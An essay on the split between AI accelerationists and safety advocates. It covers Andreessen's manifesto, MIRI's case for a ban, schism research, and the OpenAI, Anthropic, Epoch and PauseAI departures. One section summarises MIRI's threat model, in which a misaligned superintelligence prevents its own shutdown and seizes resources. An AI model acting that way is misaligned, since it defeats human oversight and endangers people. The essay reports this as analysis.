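# What AI accelerationists and AI safety advocates agree on, and why they split

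## The two camps and the people between them

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence is between accelerationists and safety advocates. The accelerationists think developers should move faster and under few restrictions. (Older left-wing thinkers and violent far-right groups have used the word "accelerationist" for quite different programmes.) Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so developers should make it safer, slow it down or stop. Accelerationists often call them "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Ethan Zuckerman argued in January 2024 that the struggle between the two camps would define how the technology evolves. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes, he writes that both sides sincerely believe their proposals "could affect the future of countless humans".

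Each camp has a movement near its centre. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and made faster AI development a moral cause. Its name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Much AI safety work has drawn people and money from EA. People in both movements talk about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. How much such a risk should count depends partly on ethics. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a chief moral concern today. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only to the extent that it is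 good or bad for particular people, which in this debate mostly means people now alive.

A few other terms help in analysing the quarrel. Technological determinism is the view that human choices can do little to change the course of technology. A schism divides a group with common beliefs into rival groups that each claim to be true to those beliefs. A crux is a question that would change someone's conclusion if they answered it differently. Oversight means rules and institutions that let people outside an AI developer check, limit or stop what it does.

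### Two founding texts

Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the best-known accelerationist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023 (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that societies grow or die, and that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he writes, only technology can sustain growth forever. He sees markets as the way to get that technology, because buyers and sellers hold the knowledge needed to run an economy and no central planner can gather it. He also denies that technology mainly enriches its inventors, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that they capture about 2% of the value it produces.

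Andreessen presents AI as the strongest engine of growth so far. He calls it "a universal problem solver", expects an "intelligence takeoff", and lists causes of death that it could remove, from car crashes to pandemics. He argues that slowing AI causes deaths that it would have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He favors a general policy of "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", with free markets to direct it. He also lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

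Andreessen's argument is weakest on control. He asserts that "All the machines work for us" but gives no argument that very capable machines would keep doing what people want. In an essay four months earlier, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had accused people who worry about AI of spreading a moral panic.

The safety camp's text, *The Problem*, is entirely about that missing argument. It was published online in February 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. *The Problem* begins by claiming that AI will not stop at the human level. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, especially because AI systems can speed up the research that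 improves them.

MIRI then argues that such a system will pursue goals stubbornly, much as the chess program Stockfish pursues a win. Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it adapts to whatever its opponent does. Working on hard problems over long periods requires this persistence, and AI companies are trying to produce it. But developers train a network on behaviour they can observe, and nobody has a method for giving it a particular goal or checking that it has that goal. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who ate well and produced humans who crave sugar and fat. Those cravings served humans well until they invented junk food.

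A superintelligence with the wrong goal would tend to stop people from switching it off and to take resources they need to live, because both steps help with almost any goal. People could not fight it either. MIRI's lower bound on its abilities is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, so each does roughly two hundred years of thinking every week.

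MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. It therefore wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done without destroying humanity. MIRI thinks the technical problem could take several generations of researchers to solve. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who would order a shutdown and how. MIRI argues that rules in only the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, because a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it.

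The argument depends mostly on the step about goals. MIRI grants that safe designs probably exist in principle, so its leadership's 90% estimate is based on a judgement that the field is nowhere near finding one, not on a calculation.

Both texts discuss David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others. Andreessen concludes from it that a properly free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. MIRI considers the related hope that a superintelligence would keep humans around as trading partners, and replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading. People did not, for example, keep trading with horses after cars arrived. Andreessen's claim is about jobs and MIRI's is about survival, so they don't directly contradict each other.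 But Andreessen's conclusion holds only if AI stays inside the market as something people own and use, and MIRI argues that it won't stay there.

### The range among accelerationists

The founders of e/acc are the most radical of the accelerationists. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google, posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, quotes the founding creed, which is to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilizations that find and use ever more energy. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move out of biological bodies on its way to the stars. (Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and discloses this.)

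Andreessen spread a milder version. He put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and, as 404 Media pointed out, linked in the manifesto to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. But he insists there that the machinery of technology and markets is "pro-human" and serves people. Verdon's philosophy leaves room for counting a world run by machines as a success, while nothing in Andreessen's suggests that view.

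Investors and founders in this camp also have more ordinary worries. According to Justen, they fear that governments will use AI rules to extend their own power, and that large AI companies will use talk of safety for regulatory capture, shaping the rules to keep out smaller rivals and freely shared software. Fewer people identify as e/acc now than in 2024. Justen thinks its spirit passed into what he calls the Tech Right, with Andreessen and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as its leading figures. Interest in the manifesto continues at a16z, which reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a podcast conversation about it, on 1 January 2026.

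Nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", as Justen observes, so that goal does little to separate accelerationists from safety advocates. The Tech Right says that winning requires leaving companies alone and selling American chips widely, while safety advocates say that it requires regulation that makes people trust AI, and strict controls on chip exports. A nationalist is an accelerationist only if they also assume that rules at home would slow the country down.

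Some engineers oppose the alarm because they think the danger is overstated. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, agrees that human-level AI is coming. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he answered the risk of extinction in a public debate with his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio by saying, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." His answer doesn't rest on a cosmic philosophy, but it assumes that developers will recognise the danger in time and that all of them will hold back. MIRI expects neither, and argues that a cautious project can halt without stopping an incautious one.

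### The range among safety advocates

Safety advocates differ at least as much over what to do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that a pause was too little and that "we need to shut it all down". Justen describes safety advocates in Washington who ask for less than either, arguing for domestic regulation and export controls that would allow development to continue.

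Estimates of the danger vary too. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10%, but in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. MIRI quotes both figures. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has good reason to want strong precautions, but less reason than MIRI to think that only a ban would be enough.

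Some members of the safety camp, oddly, build the technology themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic, the clearest case, was founded in 2021 by seven senior OpenAI staff who reportedly left because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. Justen sets out the defence of Anthropic's strategy, which is that only a company at the frontier can do the technical research that advanced systems require, press its competitors to match its voluntary commitments, and warn governments if development goes wrong. People around Yudkowsky call Anthropic hypocritical and say it is one more company advancing a technology that could wreck the world.

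Dustin Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risk. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. Justen puts that stake at over $500 million and says it reportedly moved to a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Accelerationists infer that safety advocates have a financial motive. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the charge was convenient for Anthropic's opponents and judged that Clark and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking their fears. That is one experienced reporter's impression, and even if it is right, the rules Clark and Amodei favour could still be good for Anthropic.

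### People who fit neither camp

When Andreessen published his manifesto, many academics rejected both sides. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) mentions a separate group of critics who dismissed both as "AI hype". Many of them work on harms that AI already causes. A leading figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020. Findings in 2016 of racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools did much to spur the field. Justen sees this group merging into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, with complaints about copyright, energy and water. He adds that its members tend to dislike AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do, since many of the latter like technology.

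Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject both forecasts on other grounds. They argued in April 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and that neither utopia nor extinction is a good guide to it. Their essay became a standard point of comparison but has not produced a movement. Justen notes that nobody is holding conferences or lobbying politicians for the thesis.

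The newest arrivals are more numerous and angrier. Qureshi (2026), in a June interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, discusses "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. There has also been violence. Someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone fired on the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. On the right, Steve Bannon voices a version of this anger that adds concerns about child safety and religious values. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions, opens with portraits of Gebru, Amodei, Sacks, Bannon, Hinton and the researcher Fei-Fei Li. Only Amodei, Sacks and Hinton fit easily into one of the two camps.

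### What a two-camp picture gets wrong, and its use

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes the fullest case against dividing the debate in two. It examines the supposed conflict between "Ethics", people concerned with present social harms, and "Alignment", people concerned with AI that escapes human control. Accelerationists appear only in a list of further groups, next to regulators, libertarians, the open-source community and "d/acc", a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to accelerate defensive technologies in particular. The paper does not apply its argument to the split between accelerationists and safety advocates, but most of its reasoning holds there too.

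Bristow and colleagues point out that people disagree about many separate questions: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can steer the course of technology, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether AI companies hold too much power. The answers may correlate, but many people hold combinations that fit no stereotype. LeCun and Verdon, for example, both oppose restrictions but share little else. Bristow and colleagues also warn about the practical effects of what political scientists call ideological sorting. Once people have sorted themselves into two exclusive groups, each group finds it easier to caricature the other and loses its "surprising validators", the members who will say publicly when the other side is right.

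A short essay, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, makes a sharper objection. It divides the field into doomers, realists and boosters, and says that on almost every important issue two of these groups agree against the third. Doomers and realists think that AI carries serious risks and that boosters play them down. Realists and boosters think that extinction should not be a large worry at present. Doomers and boosters think that AI is progressing extremely fast and that realists refuse to see it. Anyone who looks only at accelerationists and safety advocates will miss this last agreement, because the realists who dispute it have been left out.

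Still, the two camps do disagree about whether the most advanced AI should come sooner or later. Even Bristow and colleagues, who want to move past the binary they set out, trace much of the division to one disagreement, over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and show how arguments about urgency, money, regulation and good faith follow from it. The same disagreement separates MIRI from Andreessen. It does not explain Amodei's position, because he shares much of MIRI's fear and still runs a frontier AI company.

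## Whether the split is a schism

Amodei's position makes more sense given the history the two camps share. Many of the people who now fear advanced AI, and many of those racing to build it, read the same few authors, worked in the same organisations and took money from the same donors. Some observers call the quarrel a religious schism. Farrell, a professor of international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, makes that case in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay that *The Economist* ran in December 2023. Two centuries ago the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member council to direct the sciences. The economist Friedrich Hayek later described with some glee how its followers broke up into feuding sects. Farrell thinks AI engineers are splitting in the same way, into one sect that worships progress and another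 that lives in terror of godlike machines.

In Farrell's account, both sects got their picture of the future from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, that AI would then start improving itself, and that ordinary human history would end in what he called the Singularity. Farrell reads Andreessen's manifesto as a creed, and counts 113 uses of "we believe" in it. His main complaint is that this picture of the future draws attention away from other questions. For example, the British government's AI summit in November 2023 dealt with extinction and transformation, and left questions about communities, transparency and power to people meeting on its fringe.

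Farrell shows that the two camps resemble each other and have a common source. Whether there was a schism in a stricter sense depends on who belonged to which group, who left and why. Social scientists have studied those questions in churches, political parties and protest movements.

### What researchers mean by a schism

The Italian Communist Party split in 1991 into two parties, one of which kept the communist name. For *When consensus fails*, Sani and Reicher (1998) interviewed 26 members of the two successors. The interviewees disagreed about what the old party had been, but each said that their own side carried on its true identity and that the other side contradicted it. Sani and Reicher argue that members of a group expect to agree because they think they share an identity, yet they can disagree about what that identity requires. A schism becomes possible when one faction sees the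 other's idea of the group's essence as a denial of that essence.

Their second case was the Church of England's decision to ordain women. *Contested identities and schisms in groups* (Sani and Reicher, 2000) analysed a video and a booklet that Forward in Faith, an organisation opposed to the decision, had produced for a rally. The opponents argued that ordaining women changed what the Church was, because it broke with doctrine and cut the Church off from other Christians. Some of them still meant to stay. Whether they stayed to fight or left depended on whether they expected to be able to argue their case within the Church. Sani and Reicher therefore associate schism with the combination of two perceptions, a "change of essence" and a "lack of voice".

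*Should we stay or should we go?* (2002) turned this into a causal chain and compared it with data from 211 Church of England officials who opposed the change. In the model, people first see a new norm as altering something central to the group, then believe that someone has subverted the group's identity. They then feel that they cannot voice dissent and that the group is no longer united, and those two feelings lead them to think about leaving. The officials' answers fitted the model. But everyone in the sample was on the losing side of one dispute in one church, and they reported intentions, so the result is better evidence of who considers leaving than of who leaves.

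*When "we" leave "them"* (Wagoner, Barreto and Rinella, 2019) defines a schism as a faction breaking away to create another group or join an existing one, so a person resigning alone does not count. The paper's first study, with 284 participants, confirmed that a schism involves both leaving and forming or joining another group. Its second, with 261, found that the psychology behind wanting to leave differs from the psychology behind supporting a schism.

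Sociologists give less weight to belief. Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, followed 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian bodies over a century and counted 68 schisms. They argue that churches usually live with disagreement and split when a central authority tries to increase its control. American Methodists disagreed about slavery from 1784 and stayed together under a compromise from 1816, but split in the 1840s after their General Conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had become a slaveholder. A denomination one year after its founding or a merger was about five times as likely to split as one that had just been through a schism, and the difference faded within fifteen to twenty years. There was no significant difference between the effects of mergers and foundings. Denominations in a liberal federation,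 which Sutton and Chaves take as a sign of tolerance for dissent, split at roughly 30% of the rate of the others. They had also expected growth or centralisation of a denomination's own agencies to raise the risk, but found no measurable effect.

Most quarrels inside movements never become schisms. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) uses "infighting" only for disputes that leave the ties between activists intact, and notes that such disputes can help a movement decide what it stands for. The National Organization for Women went beyond infighting when conservative members from Ohio left over its support for abortion rights and later formed their own organization. The paper also quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel's remark that people with much in common often wrong each other worse than strangers do.

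These studies suggest what to look for in the AI quarrel:

- **Common origin.** The two sides once belonged to the same group.
- **Rival claims.** Each side says that it is the true heir of that group.
- **A triggering change.** The people who left saw some change as a betrayal, and had usually given up on reversing it from inside.
- **Exit.** They left together, and founded or joined something else.
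- **Excess hostility.** The two sides dislike each other more than their difference in belief would explain.

### The common ancestry

Some of the people most interested in Vinge's idea were the Extropians, a largely libertarian circle that formed in California in the late 1980s and argued on an email list through the 1990s. They wanted longer lives, greater intelligence and the settlement of space. Yudkowsky joined their discussions as a teenager. He wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring it about by building a superhuman AI. Over the next few years he came to believe that such a machine would not be kind to people by default, and the institute, now called MIRI, turned to that problem.

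The organisation that now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence began by trying to build one quickly. If anyone abandoned inherited beliefs, it was Yudkowsky, and an accelerationist could fairly claim to be the more orthodox Extropian. But his change of mind was not a schism, because the institute changed its position with him and no faction had to leave.

Yudkowsky started the rationalist movement to improve human reasoning and to stop AI from destroying humanity. The movement then brought that worry into the industry, and Farrell credits it with making AI's pioneers preoccupied with existential risk. Three years later, Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, revisited the movement's history, including abusive experiments and race science, because its alumni now ask for public trust on AI. Both writers use religious vocabulary, and Duncan's headings include a prophet, a gospel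 and apostles. A community's conduct is relevant to whether people should trust its members with power, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. One reader made much the same complaint in a comment on Farrell's essay, which gives space to jokes about Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction that it might have given to Yudkowsky's arguments.

### Where effective accelerationism came from

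The idea of a schism is weakest when applied to effective accelerationism, although it has its widest appeal there because the name suggests a breakaway from effective altruism.

The two Italian parties fought over a history that both wanted. Verdon and his fellow founders modeled their name on EA's in 2022 to mock EA, and did not claim to be the real effective altruists. Their creed about energy has a different aim from EA's, which is to do the most good. A claim to the older Extropian inheritance would be more plausible, since both camps can picture a future of abundance spread across the stars. That makes them rivals over a vision, which is a looser kind of rivalry than one over a group both belonged to.

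Accelerationists also have intellectual ancestors whom safety advocates mostly don't share. Andreessen's list of patron saints includes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Farrell puts among Vinge's optimistic heirs. It also includes the free-market economists Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman, and the British philosopher Nick Land. Land argued in the 1990s that capitalism and technology form a single runaway process that people do not control, and he welcomed it. Andreessen credits him with the term "techno-capital machine". Farrell quotes e/acc's faith in a "technocapital Singularity", a phrase that combines Land's word with Vinge's.

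Sociologists of religion have terms for this. Pitchford, Bader and Stark, in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, define a sect as a group that splits from a parent and keeps traditional beliefs. A cult, which they mean as a neutral term, has beliefs that are new to the society around it, either because someone invented them there or because someone imported them. Farrell uses both words for both camps. On these definitions e/acc comes closer to the second, because its founders combined materials from several places and had no parent group to leave. (Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put both camps, along with several older movements, under one label, TESCREAL.)

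The plainest difficulty with calling the split a schism is that Andreessen, Sacks and LeCun never belonged to effective altruism or the rationalists. Andreessen and Sacks came from software companies and investing, and LeCun from decades of academic and industrial research. They share some of the safety camp's premises, which the next sections examine, but they reached them by other routes. Their split with the safety advocates is more like one between a movement and a counter-movement.

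### The splits inside organisations

The record looks very different inside the AI companies and the groups that watch them, where people had actually belonged to something.

Altman, Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015. According to Farrell, they made it a nonprofit so that it would face the dangers of machine intelligence. They did not have to break away from another group to do this. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Farrell writes that incentives shifted as the money came in, and that some staff "defected" to found Anthropic because they feared OpenAI now cared more about the opportunities than the dangers.

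That departure passes nearly every test. The founders had held senior posts at OpenAI, left as a group, and built a direct competitor. Both companies say they are developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, and each implies that it does so better than the other. The founders' reported grievance concerned OpenAI's purpose. The evidence on voice is weaker, because people that senior can certainly make themselves heard, and their complaint seems to have been that they could not rely on the leadership to act on what it heard. The timing would also fit Sutton and Chaves's findings, since the exit came within two years of a large change in who held authority, though those findings come from a century of Protestant churches and are only a loose guide to one company.

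The schism between Altman and Amodei does little to explain the quarrel between accelerationists and safety advocates, because it doesn't divide those two camps. Both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. They inherited the same fear of AI but disagreed about who could be trusted to build it.

A second break nearly followed in November 2023. OpenAI's board, whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission, dismissed Altman on the 17th, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were off the board. Farrell mentions reports of clashes over AI risk, money and power, but the board's stated reason was candour, so it remains unclear how much beliefs about AI contributed to the dismissal. The departure of so many staff would have made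 this a schism, but it never happened.

Some of the losing side did leave the following year. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, a name that clearly lays claim to the original mission. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the work on controlling future systems, said that safety had taken second place to products, and went to Anthropic. Wagoner and colleagues include a faction joining an existing group in their account of schism. Whether a handful of departures over several months amount to a faction is a matter of judgement.

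The clearest move from one camp to the other came in April 2025, when three researchers left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch is a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and has drawn much of its money from safety funders. The founders of Mechanize share the belief that AI will transform the economy, and they want it to happen sooner. This case clearly has a common origin and a group exit. But in Sani and Reicher's cases, those who leave accuse the parent group of changing. Here the founders had changed while Epoch had not, and they made no such accusation. Safety advocates were the ones who complained of betrayal, and several objected that research they had valued for its caution was now helping a company speed up that transformation.

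Campaigners have also split, over whether to break the law rather than over acceleration. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants to halt the most advanced AI development by lawful means. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that two activists who had taken part in PauseAI, and who wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," says Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate American organisation. Stop AI held protests against OpenAI, then removed both its founders in 2025. PauseAI was about a year old when the first split happened, which is when Sutton and Chaves would expect trouble. The removal of Stop AI's founders goes against their finding that a recent schism makes another one less likely.

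### A resignation that was not a schism

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Duncan calls pretraining the engine-room work that makes large models capable. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and cared more about beating each other than about safety.

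Coxon's account doesn't support reading his departure as a schism within Anthropic, though the company's founders had left OpenAI five years earlier over much the same worry. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would later lead it to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also said people inside the company used something like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing on, but he did not say that Anthropic had already betrayed its purpose. He left by himself after four months, and no new group formed around him.

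Two current employees agreed with Coxon in public, according to Huamani. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was one of those who spoke up. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, quotes him: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger stayed even though he holds much the same belief about the danger as Coxon, who left. Sani and Reicher would expect some dissenters to stay wherever they can speak, and Sutton and Chaves's tolerant churches also split less. But letting researchers say such things in public does not by itself give them a say in how fast the company moves.

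### Hostility, and what it proves

Public hostility reached its worst point after the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing the bomb and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) noted that he had recently written that advances in AI would lead to human extinction. Lozano and Oyekanmi's Associated Press report, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), ran under a headline describing him as "a 20-year-old AI doomer".

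Safety groups condemned the attack at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI told Goldman that none of these explicitly called for violence and that the suspect had never been a member. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act".

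Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives a very different account in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. He calls the suspect a PauseAI member with six roles in its online community, and describes the attack as the predictable endpoint of a lavishly funded ideology. He puts the funding at more than $1 billion. Much of the factual dispute is over whether someone with roles on an open chat server counts as a member. Tan supports his larger claim, that the ideology led to the attack, with what the suspect read and wrote in the months before it. That evidence makes it likely that predictions of extinction mattered to this man, but it doesn't show that the ideology leads people to violence, since nearly all of those who hold it have not been violent.

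In Goldman's article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the safety movement, makes the narrower and more defensible claim that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns in the same article against lumping together people who want a pause and people who want to destroy technology by force, and says that ignoring the first group's concerns can feed resentment on the fringes. These points are compatible, and organisations that predict the end of the world have reason to take both seriously.

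Coxon's resignation brought a different accusation. Ough reports that Musk, who co-founded OpenAI out of concern about AI and now owns a competitor, called the episode a "psy op" and said that someone had long been planning it. He was replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had noticed that AI doomers' accounts spread Coxon's thread in its first minutes. Thayer also pointed to two funders of safety work with ties to Anthropic: Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws on the fortune of another Anthropic investor, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. These ties are real, but people who fear AI would quickly share such a warning without being told to. If the theory were true, Anthropic's own investors would also have promoted an attack on the company while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

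The hostility between accelerationists and safety advocates can't show that they were ever close, because their beliefs would make even strangers bitter. Safety advocates think accelerationists may kill everyone on Earth, and Andreessen thinks delay is a form of murder. Comparing the hostility with the difference in belief is therefore less useful here than in most quarrels. Simmel's remark fits better inside the safety camp, where Yudkowsky's circle calls Anthropic hypocritical and PauseAI US expelled people who agreed with it about nearly everything except breaking the law.

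### Money as a rival explanation

Financial interest may explain all of this without a theory of schism. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and rules that slowed those companies down would cost it money. Farrell recalls that Andreessen once made more nuanced arguments, about the humility of engineers and about dealing with AI's problems as they arise, and he attributes the change to the pull of the schism. A simpler possible explanation is that AI investors had more to lose by October 2023, when governments in Washington, London and Brussels were all working on AI rules.

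Financial interest alone can't explain which side a company takes, though, if both fighting rules and asking for them serve that interest. The critics in Ough's article say that Anthropic and OpenAI gain from public fear, the familiar charge of regulatory capture. A narrower version of the theory says that large incumbents should want rules, while start-ups and their investors should resist them. That fits Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic, but not Meta, which was as large as any of them when LeCun was its best-known opponent of the alarm about AI.

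Financial interest also doesn't explain every individual's position. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI in the same posts.

Money and belief both contributed to splits within organisations. Sutton and Chaves found that the wealth of the surrounding society made no difference to how often churches split, but they measured national conditions such as business failures, not who funded a particular church. Research on protest movements is more relevant here. Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe the sociologist Deborah Balser's comparison of four organisations, including the American Federation of Labor and the environmental group Earth First!. She found that internal disputes did not inevitably end in a split, and that outside conditions such as money, allies and repression helped determine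 whether they did. OpenAI's history resembles this pattern. Microsoft's investment was part of the change that Anthropic's founders distrusted, and in 2023 Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat by Altman's supporters to leave credible. Anthropic's founders could afford to leave because investors who shared their fears, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, were ready to fund a new company.

The difference between a schism and a counter-movement matters in practice. If Sani and Reicher are right, a group can keep its dissenters by giving them a real chance to change its direction, and a worried researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI might stay if given that chance. The same offer would mean little to Andreessen or Sacks, who never belonged to the safety movement and don't want to.

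## The shared premise that AI will transform the world

Andreessen and MIRI never belonged to the same movement, but both write as though AI will remake the world. How far they agree depends on what that means, because people in this debate make three claims of very different sizes and often shift between them. The smallest, the general-purpose claim, is that AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, which economists call general-purpose technologies because they spread into nearly every industry. The industrial-revolution claim is larger. It holds that AI will be transformative, meaning that it will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The superintelligence claim is that AI will exceed the best humans at nearly everything and take over the work of improving itself.

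Someone who accepts the superintelligence claim will almost always accept the two smaller claims, but many people accept one of the smaller claims and nothing stronger.

### What each camp has written

Safety advocates mostly make the superintelligence claim, because their fear depends on it. MIRI makes it outright, as does the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can slow it but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

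People at Anthropic make this prediction less firmly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that an AI system "may" soon be smart enough to develop its own successor, and that this would utterly transform the economy and the wider world. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says such a system could bring enormous good in science and healthcare, but could also make it more likely that people lose control of AI.

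The accelerationists' founding texts are at least as bold. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* quotes a line in which Andreessen wants a "positive feedback loop" between intelligence and energy, to "drive them both to infinity". That goes well beyond electricity, but his loop connects intelligence with energy rather than an AI with its successor, so it supports the industrial-revolution claim more clearly than the superintelligence claim. Verdon, who expects intelligence to leave biological bodies behind, accepts all three claims. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, a 2025 article in *Science*, includes the aim of "radical societal change" in its definition of AI accelerationism.

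In August 2025, Sacks declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), his post said that fears about jobs are overhyped, runaway superintelligence hasn't come to pass, and humans are still firmly in charge. He was describing events up to 2025, and superintelligence could still come later. But his case for leaving companies alone requires only that AI be a general-purpose technology, and it is harder to make if AI will become superintelligent.

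Critics of both camps tend to miss this difference. *Effective obfuscation* quotes one critic who says that both ideologies "embrace as a given" that a super-powerful AI will arrive soon. This is a fair description of Verdon and Yudkowsky, but not of Sacks.

### A quarrel about the history of technology

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini ask why informed people disagree about whether AI will transform society at all. They read a century of forecasts to find the assumptions behind them, setting aside whether the change would be good or bad. They did not run a survey or test any AI systems.

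Fisher and Severini set that question aside and group Altman, who promises an "unimaginably great" future, with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of extinction. They call this camp "transformationalists". Some in it think the transformation is certain, and others think it is only likely. The opposing "skeptics" are a looser group. Some make their own long-range forecasts and predict slower growth, while others think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

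Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it if it did
- how long a stretch of history a forecaster should extrapolate from
- whether technology will keep growing exponentially

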